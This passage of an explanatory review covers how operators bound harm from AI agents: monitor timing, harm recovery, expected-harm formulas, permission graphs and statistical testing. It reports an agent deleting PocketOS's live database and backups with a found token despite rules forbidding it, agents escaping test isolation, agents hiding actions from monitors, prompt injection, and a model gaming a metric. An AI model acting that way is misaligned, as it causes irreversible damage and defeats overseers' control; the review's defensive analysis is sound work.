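The text patterns flagged most of the bad runs, but their timing was no better than choosing a step at random, which would score 24%. On average, their first alert came five steps before anything had gone wrong. The usual measure, the share of bad runs flagged, would not have shown this poor timing.

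The language model did much better. It flagged about 85% of all bad runs in time (the product of its two rates). In the other 15%, it gave no alert or gave one too early or too late. Its early intervention rate was lowest for agents that gave themselves extra permissions (72%) and those that leaked data (78%), and was 100% for destructive actions. Each of these three rates is based on only about 18 runs.

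The three-step allowance suits harm that builds up gradually. If the first bad step deletes a database, an alert one step later is too late. The language model's typical alert came at the first bad step, before the agent carried it out, so in most cases it would have prevented the action, provided the alert itself halts the agent. If a person has to respond and the agent takes a step every ten seconds, three steps give them half a minute to do so.

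False alarms can slow that response. Felicia and colleagues assume that about 8% of runs are bad, in which case 60% of the language model's alerts are correct. Most operators would hope for far fewer bad runs, and at one in 1,000 the same monitor would raise about 59 false alarms for each real one. Staff who get that many false alarms may well stop acting on alerts, just as Knight's staff didn't act on the 97 emails.

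Language models wrote the runs, so the runs are tidier than real ones, as Felicia and colleagues acknowledge. Runs of 13 steps also leave little room for delay, and an agent that knew about the monitor might hide what it was doing. The results are good evidence that monitors differ greatly in timing, but an operator can't use 89% as the detection rate for their own system.

### How well agents repair harm

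Operators may also want agents to repair harm after it has been stopped. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a benchmark of 50 tasks that tests this. Each task takes place on a virtual computer on which an agent has already done some harm, such as exposing personal data, losing files or starting a malicious program. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to repair the harm.

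The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons in which people said which of two written recovery plans they preferred, and trained a small model to predict these preferences. They then compared three versions of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One worked without help. The other two each drew up ten plans and carried out the best one. The trained model picked the best plan in one version, and another language model with a written list of criteria picked it in the other.

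Human judges compared the complete recoveries. Based on their choices, people would prefer the version with the trained model to the unaided agent an estimated 67% of the time, and the version with written criteria an estimated 61% of the time. Choosing among several plans therefore helped, especially when the agent had only 15 steps.

But the study measured preference, so the results don't show how much of the harm each agent undid. People could prefer one recovery to another even when neither restored the lost files. The people who compared the written plans also tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted fixes over thorough ones and long-term prevention. This may be sensible for a misplaced file, but after a break-in, a quick fix can leave the intruder's access in place. People also often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and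 1 is perfect agreement.

One of the tasks also includes harm that better planning can't fully undo. An agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, and posts the file again in the right place with an explanation. This is about as good a response as anyone could give, but a person who has already read the spreadsheet still knows what it contains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harm is irreversible. They also assume that something else has already detected the harm, so their test doesn't measure time to detection.

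### Putting detection and repair into one formula

To estimate how much detection and repair reduce the harm, an operator needs the chance that both succeed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the money lost times the amount owed. For one kind of harm done by an agent, their version is

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

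The blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of records or dollars. The other two factors are

probability of a harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)^T

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ), with ψ = P(detected in time) × P(remediated, if detected).

Here h is the chance that any one step is harmful, and T is the number of steps before someone reviews the agent's work. The recoverability ψ is the share of the harm the operator can expect to undo.

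For example, the travel company's backup recovers 95% of deleted bookings, which would reduce a direct loss of $240,000 to $12,000. But if the company keeps each backup for only a week, and there is a 90% chance that someone notices the deletion within that week, then ψ is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the expected direct loss is $34,800. Most of this comes from the 10% chance that nobody notices in time and the company loses the full $240,000. Someone relying on the backup test alone would have concluded that the direct loss was safely below the $20,000 limit.

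If each step has a 0.004 chance of being harmful (h = 0.004), the chance of at least one harmful action is 4.7% in a run of 12 steps and 9.2% in a run of 24. Nagaraj and Lee write that this chance grows more than proportionally with the number of steps, but their formula implies slightly less than proportional growth. The formula doesn't count how many harmful actions occur, so if an agent can do the same harm hundreds of times, the estimate also needs to include the correction window.

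More seriously, the factors tend to get worse together. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the people who might detect them, and uses permissions that normally go unused. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack raises h from 0.004 to 0.18, lowers ψ from 0.85 to 0.25 and makes the blast radius 2.5 times larger. With these numbers, the formula gives an expected harm about 240 times larger than in normal operation.

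An operator who multiplies the average values of each factor will miss much of this. In the simulation, where 3% of sessions are under attack, that method gives an expected loss of $838 per session instead of the true $1,775. The gap is wider for extreme losses, since attacks cause 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration and describe estimating real ones as an unsolved problem. But the method is likely to underestimate losses wherever attackers are the main danger. The travel company's 90% chance of noticing a deletion was for accidental deletions, and the company should assume a lower chance for deliberate ones.

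### A theorem about irreversible harm

If an action is irreversible, nobody can remediate it, so ψ is zero no matter how quickly someone detects it. Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a theorem about which safeguards can make a deployment acceptable. They consider reviewing actions, making harm reversible or smaller, and prevention, which means making the catastrophic action impossible for the agent.

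The theorem measures risk by expected shortfall at level τ, which for τ = 0.99 is the average loss over the worst 1% of sessions. Suppose a catastrophic action costs at least θ and happens in a share p of sessions under the worst attack considered. Then without prevention, whatever the operator spends on the other two safeguards,

expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p/(1 − τ)).

In their example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.0059. Out of 10,000 sessions, about 59 contain a catastrophe, so the average loss in the worst 1% (100 sessions) is at least about $29,500. If the operator will accept an average of only $2,500, no amount of review or repair is enough. An operator can work this out before building the agent, because the calculation requires only θ, p and the acceptable loss.

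Nagaraj and Lee assume that review and repair have no effect on catastrophic losses. Even perfect review and repair would then eliminate only the other losses, leaving the catastrophic ones unchanged. The theorem follows almost directly from this assumption, so an operator has to ask whether the assumption is true of their own system.

The assumption holds when review happens after the action. An employee who reads the travel agent's sent messages every evening may discover that it has leaked the passport numbers, but can't get them back. The assumption fails if the employee has to approve each message before the server sends it, because they then have a chance to stop the leak, even though it would be just as irreversible once sent. StepShield's monitors would also violate the assumption, because they judge each step before the agent carries it out.

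Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. If review blocks the catastrophic action with probability q, the lower bound is multiplied by 1 − q. To reduce the bound from nearly $30,000 to $2,500, review has to block about 92% of catastrophic actions. But $50,000 was the smallest catastrophe in their example, and many cost more. When they simulated the losses, the expected shortfall from catastrophes was about $148,000, so by the same scaling review would have to block more than 98%. In an earlier simulation in the same chapter, a reviewer blocks 90% of the harmful actions they look at, which is below both thresholds. StepShield's language model flagged 95% of bad runs, so it would fall short of 98% even if every alert had come in time.

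So the theorem shows that, for irreversible harm to be acceptable, the operator needs a safeguard that works before the action. This doesn't have to be prevention, but if it is review, it has to be very reliable. A large number of sessions makes this harder. In Nagaraj and Lee's earlier simulation, review alone lets a catastrophe through in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, or about 660 a year for a service with a million sessions a year.

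The travel company's risk of a leak depends largely on how often the agent attempts one. If an employee who approves messages stops 98% of attempted leaks, and the agent attempts one a year, the company can expect a leak about once in fifty years. If an attacker gets the agent to try every day, the company can expect a leak about every seven weeks, or more often if the attacker learns which messages the employee tends to approve.

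## Permission scopes as evidence

When review can't catch enough harmful actions, an operator can try to make those actions impossible by limiting the agent's permission scope, the set of resources and operations formally granted to it. The operator may then offer the scope as evidence that the deployment is low-stakes. This argument has five premises, and each needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
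|---|---|
| The scope lists every operation the agent has permission to carry out | A search for every credential the agent could find, and a test of what each one allows |
| Something outside the agent enforces the scope | Attempts at forbidden operations by every known route, all of which fail |
| Nothing else acts on the agent's behalf | A map of the programs, agents and people that use what the agent writes |
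| Each permitted operation can do only minor harm | The cost of the worst arguments that each tool accepts |
| Permitted operations do only minor harm in combination | A search for harmful sequences, or an enforced cap on the total |

If all five are true, the operator doesn't need to know how capable the agent is or what it will try to do. But the argument fails if any one is false, and an operator can be wrong about several at once.

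### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor's and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, it decided to fix a mismatched credential by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It did so with a single call, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted.

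PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes, so any list they made of the agent's permissions would have been wrong. He also says that Railway's tokens can't be limited, which Railway disputes. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes tokens that work for a whole account, one workspace, or one project and even one environment within it. PocketOS's token had the broadest access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

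Even if Abdelwahab is right, these levels limit where a token works, not which operations it allows. A token for managing the live service's domains could presumably still have deleted the live database.

The backups were in the same volume as the data, so they gave no independent protection. The newest separate backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms and their bookings were missing from the system. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports from both sides that Railway later recovered the data, but Crane didn't know for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible. If one credential can delete both the data and the backup, a worst-case estimate should assume that none of the data can be recovered.

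Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. However, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a warning in the prompt removes none of an agent's capabilities. Volumes deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted volumes immediately. An operator therefore has to test whether limits are enforced on every route, including routes that nobody meant the agent to use. OpenAI's agents left their supposedly isolated tests through such unintended routes.

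Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay would have made the deletion easy to undo, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. An operator who relies on a delay like this should check that the same token can't shorten or cancel it.

### Following the permission graph

An operator can work out an agent's effective reach by drawing a graph. Each node is something the agent might use or affect, and a link from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can read, use or change the second. The operator starts with a list containing only the agent and keeps adding whatever the listed nodes link to until nothing new appears. The graph for PocketOS needs only six nodes, including the agent.

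| Round | What the operator adds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unrelated file | The agent can read it |
| 2 | The token | The file contains it |
| 3 | The hosting account | The token works for everything in the account |
| 4 | The live database volume | The account can delete it |
| 5 | The backups | They are in the same volume |

The agent was nominally working on staging, but its effective reach included the live database and the backups. The operator can also use the graph to test possible fixes. Without the token in the file, the search would have ended after the first round. If PocketOS had kept backups with a different provider, under a password the agent couldn't find, the agent could still have deleted the live database but not those backups.

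Some operations need two things at once, such as a token and a code from somebody's phone. For these operations, the operator should add the target only when both are on the list.

This method gives an upper limit only if the graph includes every link. Crane would have left out the link from the token to the volume, because he thought the token was for domains. PocketOS could have found the link by creating the same kind of token in an empty account and trying to delete a test volume with it.

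Permission to read can also give an agent more access than it appears to. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent with access to email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links. If the travel company's mailbox receives the reset links for its hosting account, an agent that can read the mailbox may be able to use them to take over that account.

### When permissions can change

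A permission graph describes access at one moment. If an agent can create accounts, issue tokens or edit access rules, it can add new links to the graph, so the operator also has to consider which links could ever exist.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question with a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and their rights in the cells. In one example, a program called Sam creates two files, then lets another program, Joe, run one and read the other:

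| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, makes one or more simple changes, such as adding a right or creating a new column. One command creates a file and makes its creator the owner. Another lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could give a right to someone who shouldn't have it.

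The answer is easy to find for Sam and Joe. Only an owner can hand out rights, so Joe can't get permission to change Data unless Sam gives it to him. But Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. The commands can imitate any computer program, using the table as memory, so that a right leaks only if the program reaches a certain point. An algorithm that always detected the leak could therefore tell whether any program will stop. Alan Turing had proved decades earlier that no algorithm can solve this problem, called the halting problem, for every program.

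The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to designing programming languages, where no method can detect ambiguity in every grammar, but people can still design grammars they know are unambiguous. They also give an algorithm for systems in which every command makes only one change, but concede that such systems aren't very realistic, since even creating a file with an owner takes two changes.

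The theorem also depends on sequences of unlimited length. An operator who is sure to stop the agent after k actions could in principle try every sequence of k commands, though the number of sequences quickly becomes unmanageable as k grows.

Comparing the permissions before and after a run is also not enough. Harrison and colleagues describe a command that gives a program the right to read a file and then immediately removes that right. The permission table is the same afterwards, but the program has had a chance to read the file.

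It's more practical to restrict the commands. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warn that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, so informal arguments often miss what an attacker can exploit. They and Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, worked on a system now known as the take-grant model. It represents permissions as a graph that only four rules can change:

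- If a program has the "take" right over another, it can take any right that the other one has.
- If it has the "grant" right over another, it can give the other one any right that it has itself.
- A program can create new nodes.
- A program can remove rights that it has over another node.

If the travel company's email agent has the take right over a scheduling program that can edit the bookings, the agent can take the right to edit them too. In the simplest version, where every node can act and all might cooperate, a right can spread between two nodes exactly when a chain of take and grant links connects them, whichever way the links point. A computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though programs can create any number of new nodes.

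The disadvantage is that the rules are fixed, so a company that wants a right to spread only after two managers approve can't express that in the basic model. The sharing question also covers only rights, not copies of the data. If a colleague puts the contents of a private file in a shared mailbox, the agent can read them without ever getting the right to read the file.

So an operator who wants a scope they can check should restrict the permission system as well as the agent. The simplest restriction is to give the agent no way to change permissions, directly or through another program. The agent's actions then can't change the access matrix, and following the graph once is enough to check the scope. At the other extreme, if an agent has administrator rights over a cloud account, it may be impossible to work out everything it could gain.

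Shi and colleagues apply the halting problem to agents by imagining one that simulates a program and carries out a forbidden deletion if the program stops. Since nobody can always predict whether a program will stop, nobody can always predict whether an agent will attempt something its permissions forbid. They conclude that static permissions can't govern agents, which I think goes too far.

The theorem is about predicting what an agent will attempt, but the operator doesn't need that prediction if the operating system blocks the deletion.

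### Programs that act for the agent

An agent that never gains a new right may still be able to use another program's legitimate authority by tricking that program into misusing it. The computer scientist Norm Hardy called the tricked program a confused deputy. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) traces the problem to programs that have more authority than their task needs.

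The travel company's payment software becomes a confused deputy if the email agent adds a false supplier to the approved list and submits an invoice. The agent's permission scope doesn't include the bank account, but the software never checks whether the submitter is allowed to spend money. If it checked, the false invoice would fail. The company could then give the agent an explicit limit, such as $500 a day, and its spending power would at least appear in its scope.

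A coding agent may be able to act through programs that have more access than it does. Suppose it can't touch the live database but can edit a script that another program runs every night with an administrator's password. The permission graph should then link the agent to the script, and the script to everything the password opens. People who act on an agent's messages, such as a bookkeeper, belong in the graph for the same reason.

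Iyer and Babu call language-model agents "confused deputies by construction", because they act on instructions in ordinary language, which an attacker can hide in an email or a file. An operator therefore can't dismiss the worst case by arguing that the agent itself has no reason to cause it. This doesn't raise a bound that already assumes the worst behaviour.

When a company runs several agents, each can act as a deputy for the others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes screening for this by linking one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it has permission to do, plus everything that any agent it can reach through these links has permission to do. If an email agent writes to a task list that a payment agent reads, the email agent's effective autonomy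 includes making payments.

Finding the links among n agents with up to m permissions each requires comparing at most n(n − 1)m² pairs of permissions. For 50 agents with 100 permissions each, that is 24.5 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle. Finding out what each agent actually reads and writes is likely to be much harder.

Parisel counts a link only if the two agents' permissions lie far enough apart in the company's structure. The distance between two different resources is

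d = F × 2^−(2D+1),

where D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both, and F rises from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the data. If F is 1.75, two resources in the same team at depth 3 are about 0.014 apart. Two resources that share only a division at depth 1 are 0.21875 apart.

This distance can help a security team decide what to review first, but it shouldn't decide what goes into a damage bound. As Parisel acknowledges, it measures separation, not severity, so reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero. The threshold also matters a great deal. In Parisel's worked example with ten agents, four links meet the threshold of 0.21875. Three meet it exactly, so raising the threshold to 0.22 would leave only one.

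An operator who wants an upper limit would set the threshold to zero and keep every link. In a company where all agents can message each other, each agent's effective autonomy would then include everything that any of them can do. That limit may be too large to be useful, but Parisel intends the links as a cautious screen and doesn't claim that every link leads to real harm.

### Small permissions and their combinations

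The remaining premises are that each permitted operation is minor and that combinations of these operations are minor too. *Bounded Agents* tests a defence against harmful combinations. Every tool call must pass through a gateway outside the model. The gateway records what the agent has done in the session and refuses any call that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside the company.

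The paper proves that the gateway prevents every prohibited outcome by refusing the second action of each pair on the forbidden list, as long as each outcome requires at least one of those pairs. It's much harder to know that the list is complete. The paper suggests measuring what share of the prohibited outcomes the list covers, but even a score of 100% wouldn't account for outcomes that nobody wrote down.

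In 544 test cases where an attacker tried to steal data, the full list of forbidden pairs stopped every attack, but removing a single pair let 39.9% succeed. In another set of tests, the list contained the pair needed to stop two kinds of data-export tools, but they got past the gateway because the software had labelled them as tools for writing. The gateway also starts a new record for each session, so an agent that can carry information between sessions could read a file in one and send it in the next.

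One of the paper's experiments is especially relevant to a damage bound because it doesn't rely on the model resisting the attack. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Depending on the setting, 75% to 100% of attempts to send data or money to an outsider succeeded without the gateway, and none succeeded with it. This is good evidence that the gateway enforces its rules, though the test used the benchmark's attacks and didn't search for the most harmful ones.

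Single calls were a bigger problem. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the 510 attacks in a separate category of direct harm succeeded. These attacks needed only one permitted call, and the gateway doesn't check a call's arguments. For example, a permission to pay a hotel can also allow a payment to a thief. To support the premise that each operation is minor, an operator also has to limit the arguments, as the shop does by capping refunds at $50.

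Restrictions also make agents less useful, because much legitimate work consists of reading something and then sending something. Across 949 test cases, the share of tasks the agent completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact calls, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

Under the containment theorem in *Bounded Agents*, a helper's blast radius is no larger than that of the agent above it. The theorem relies on a budget that carries over when one agent delegates to another. An agent can use a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the resource's weight fits within the remaining budget. If an agent starts with a budget of 1 and uses 0.6, a helper it then calls can't use any resource with a weight above 0.4.

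The theorem doesn't establish that the first agent's reach is acceptable, and it allows every helper to have the same reach. The paper suggests basing the weights on records that companies already keep, such as asset classifications, but those records can contain the mistake the operator needs to find. PocketOS would presumably have recorded its token as a tool for managing domains and given it a low weight.

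Another approach is to show the agent fewer tools at a time. Iyer and Babu label each tool as low, medium or high risk. Their method reveals a riskier tool only when the agent needs it for the next step towards its goal and a trusted source has authorised it. An agent summarising an email never sees the tool for sending one. If the task is to reply, the sending tool appears only after a trusted check has confirmed the recipient.

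The method chooses between possible routes to a goal by giving each one a score:

score = total cost of the steps + λ × total risk of the steps.

A low-risk step has a risk value of 0, a medium-risk step 1 and a high-risk step 4. The operator chooses λ, the weight given to risk. If every step adds 1 to a route's score before risk is counted and λ is 2, a route consisting of a single high-risk step scores 9 (1 + 2 × 4), so the method selects a low-risk route instead if there is one with eight steps or fewer. If λ is 0, the method selects the shortest route.

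In Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, this defence eliminated unauthorised access to high-risk tools, and tests with seven hosted models showed the same pattern. The defence failed when an attacker's text could forge the authorisation. It also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool it was legitimately authorised to use, and because each tool is labelled separately, it can miss tools that are dangerous only in combination.

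Hiding a tool helps only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. The PocketOS agent didn't need a tool for deleting volumes, because it could write the command itself and send it to Railway.

### What an enforced scope can prove

A complete scope enforced by something outside the agent sets an upper limit on the agent's direct effects. Suppose the travel company replaces its database tool with one that can only change the dates of a single booking, and the database rejects more than ten changes a day. If each wrong date costs at most $80 to fix, the direct damage can't exceed $800 a day.

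But suppose the payment software responds to each new date by sending the hotel a non-refundable deposit of $2,000. Ten changes could then cost $20,800, more than the company's limit of $20,000, even though the agent's scope has not changed and the database still enforces it. The company would have to check for such effects again whenever it installed or changed a program that reads the bookings.

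## What testing can show about the worst case

Most operators can't trace every program that reacts to their agent's output, so they also test the agent by running it many times in a simulated copy of its workplace and counting how often it does harm. If no run does harm, the test puts a looser upper bound on the harm rate than people may expect, and no bound on how large the harm could be.

### The rule of three

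Suppose the travel company has its agent write 10,000 emails in a simulated office, and none of them is harmful. If each email has the same chance p of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of n harmless emails in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so that is the 95% upper limit on the harm rate after n harmless emails. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

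For the travel company, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If the agent then sends a million real emails, the test result is consistent with up to 300 of them being harmful. The test also doesn't show how harmful each would be. They might all contain wrong dates that cost $80 each to fix, or one might contain 40,000 passport numbers.

To be 95% confident that a million emails have at most a 5% chance of containing even one leak, the company would need about 58 million clean trials, or 58 for every real email. Real tests are much smaller. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise with 156 tasks for each combination of model and language, so even a perfect score could not rule out a harm rate of up to 1.9% with the same confidence. A clean sample as large as Anthropic's, nearly a million tool calls, still could not rule out a rate of up to three harmful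 calls per million.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 emails are 100 variations on each of 100 situations, and the agent treats all variations of a situation alike, the company has only 100 independent trials and the limit is 3%. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding no failures in a test isn't evidence that there are none unless the testers can justify which cases they sampled and how. But a single verified severe failure can refute a safety claim even if nobody knows how common such failures are.

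Someone who already had good reason to trust the agent may find 3/n too pessimistic, and could instead use a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with their prior beliefs. If they considered every harm rate equally likely before the test, the chance of m more clean emails after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean emails, the chance of another 10,000 is about 50%, and the chance of a million more is about 1%. A more favourable prior belief raises these probabilities, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief, which needs its own evidence.

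### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that is allowed to fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. Software that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. The first failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once, and a good estimate would require more than one failure.

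Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in data from an experimental program that had become more reliable with each repair. By that trend, the program would have needed 23 repairs to reach the target reliability, and finding the last of the 23 faults would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer and each repair helps less. In one command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given average time between failures rose from 22 to 70 times that average as testing went on. They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there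 is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. Retraining an AI agent carries the same risk, so failure-free trials from before retraining are only indirect evidence about the retrained agent.

Testing thousands of copies at once, much faster than real time, helps if the system acts rarely. In Butler and Finelli's example, the expected wait falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years if the system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. But agents often take minutes to finish a task, and someone has to judge the result. At ten cents a trial, the travel company's 58 million trials would cost $5.8 million, and the company would have to repeat them for each new version.

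Littlewood and Strigini think that combining tests with other evidence, such as evidence of good engineering practice, could support somewhat stronger claims than tests alone, but could not establish these very low rates for complex software.

### Tests that look for trouble

A red team, a group of people or programs that tries to make a system do harm, can learn more from each attempt than testers who sample ordinary cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a result should shift someone's belief between two possibilities.

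Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and the two rates are equally likely. If it gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the chance that it has the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. Now suppose a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%.

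The difference between the two success rates matters because if the campaign also succeeded against 90% of acceptable models, its failure would not help testers tell whether a model was acceptable or dangerous. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and real ones are hard to get for catastrophic behaviour because testers have few models that they know to be dangerous. They could train some, but a model made dangerous deliberately may be easier to catch than one that became dangerous by accident.

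Ordinary tests still work well for common harms. About 300 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and many public test sets are larger than that. But for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, Kaur finds that even 100,000 clean prompts shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two.

### What the records of a running agent can show

An operator that already uses an agent can learn from logs of the agent's real work without running a new test. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies what such logs show about a proposed change, such as a gate that refuses commands a monitoring model flags as risky. The paper counts each run as harmful or not, so its results bound how often harm happens but not how large it is.

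In one experiment, researchers used a log of 7,200 runs without a gate to predict the harm rate under two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal. The log contained no refusals, so by itself it was compatible with any harm rate from 24.4% to 34.5% under the first gate and from 10.0% to 45.1% under the second. Both ranges included the highest acceptable rate, 25%. The researchers therefore restored saved copies of the computer environment from just before each command the gate would have blocked, and reran only what followed. This gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% they measured in live runs.

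Zhao and colleagues also prove that if a log records that harm occurred but not when, even a longer log can't show whether a gate would have stopped the agent in time. In one of their tests, leaving out the timing raised the lowest harm rate they could certify from 6.4% to 15.9%.

Differences between restored runs and live ones also limit what testing can show. Suppose the log leaves 40% of runs unresolved, and the true harm rate is two percentage points below the acceptable limit. If restoring a run can change its chance of harm by five percentage points, the error in the estimated overall harm rate can reach 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, as large as the safety margin. In that case, no test can certify a safe change more often than an unsafe one, however many reruns it uses.

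They also apply a known minimum for live tests. If the true harm rate is q and the limit is q*, the average number of runs needed is at least

kl(1 − β, α)/kl(q, q*), where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Suppose a safe system has a harm rate of 1% and the limit is 2%. If we accept a 5% chance of approving an unsafe system (α) and a 5% chance of failing to approve this safe one (β), we need at least about 850 test runs. If the harm rate is one in a million and the limit is two in a million, we need at least about 8.6 million. A better analysis can't reduce these minimums unless it uses other information.

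### Forecasting from near misses

Clean trials can also show how close the system came to causing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures that haven't happened yet. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refused once might get a harmful answer on another try. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer on any one try the request's elicitation probability, p.

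Suppose that one test request in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst request in 10,000 will have a p of about 10^−2.67, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or one in 60. Testers could then predict this risk from 1,000 requests, even if none of those requests had a p that high.

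The method does this with a straight line. It converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fits

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

to the ten highest scores, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. The line then gives the score to expect from the worst request in a larger number. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, shows that the upper ends of many distributions come close to such a line.

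Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

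The forecasts are good enough to show developers where to look for trouble, but they are too low a third of the time, so they can't serve as an upper limit. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. The researchers also assumed that deployment requests come from the same distribution as test requests.

### Where the forecasts fail

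The weakest part of the forecast is its assumption about the distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the same forecast on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models.

A straight line fitted to the highest test scores can underestimate the worst case in deployment for two reasons. The highest scores may rise faster than the line, or deployment may include a rare kind of input that the test happened to miss. In one test set, 0.32% of the prompts were a particular kind of attack. A sample of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a sample of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to a sample without attacks describes only ordinary prompts. If scores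 on ordinary prompts reveal little about scores on attacks, a better method of fitting the line would not help.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the model so that its worst scores do follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But they warn that a model can learn to score better without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

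*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures rare failures more directly. The method is to build an unsafe version of a model, sample its answers, and correct for how much more often it gives each one than the original does. Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely from the original model. The estimated chance of harm from the original is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. In the paper's tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

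The estimate can be far too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate unsafe version by sampling only from the original and focusing more of the sampling on partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm. Deliberately producing severe failures can itself be dangerous if the test isn't properly sealed off, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents attacked it during cybersecurity tests.

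All these methods still depend on which requests the testers choose. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, one rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise reports estimates that varied substantially between sets of prompts. An attacker will look for the wording that works, so a failure rate measured on ordinary wordings isn't an upper bound on the failure rate under attack.

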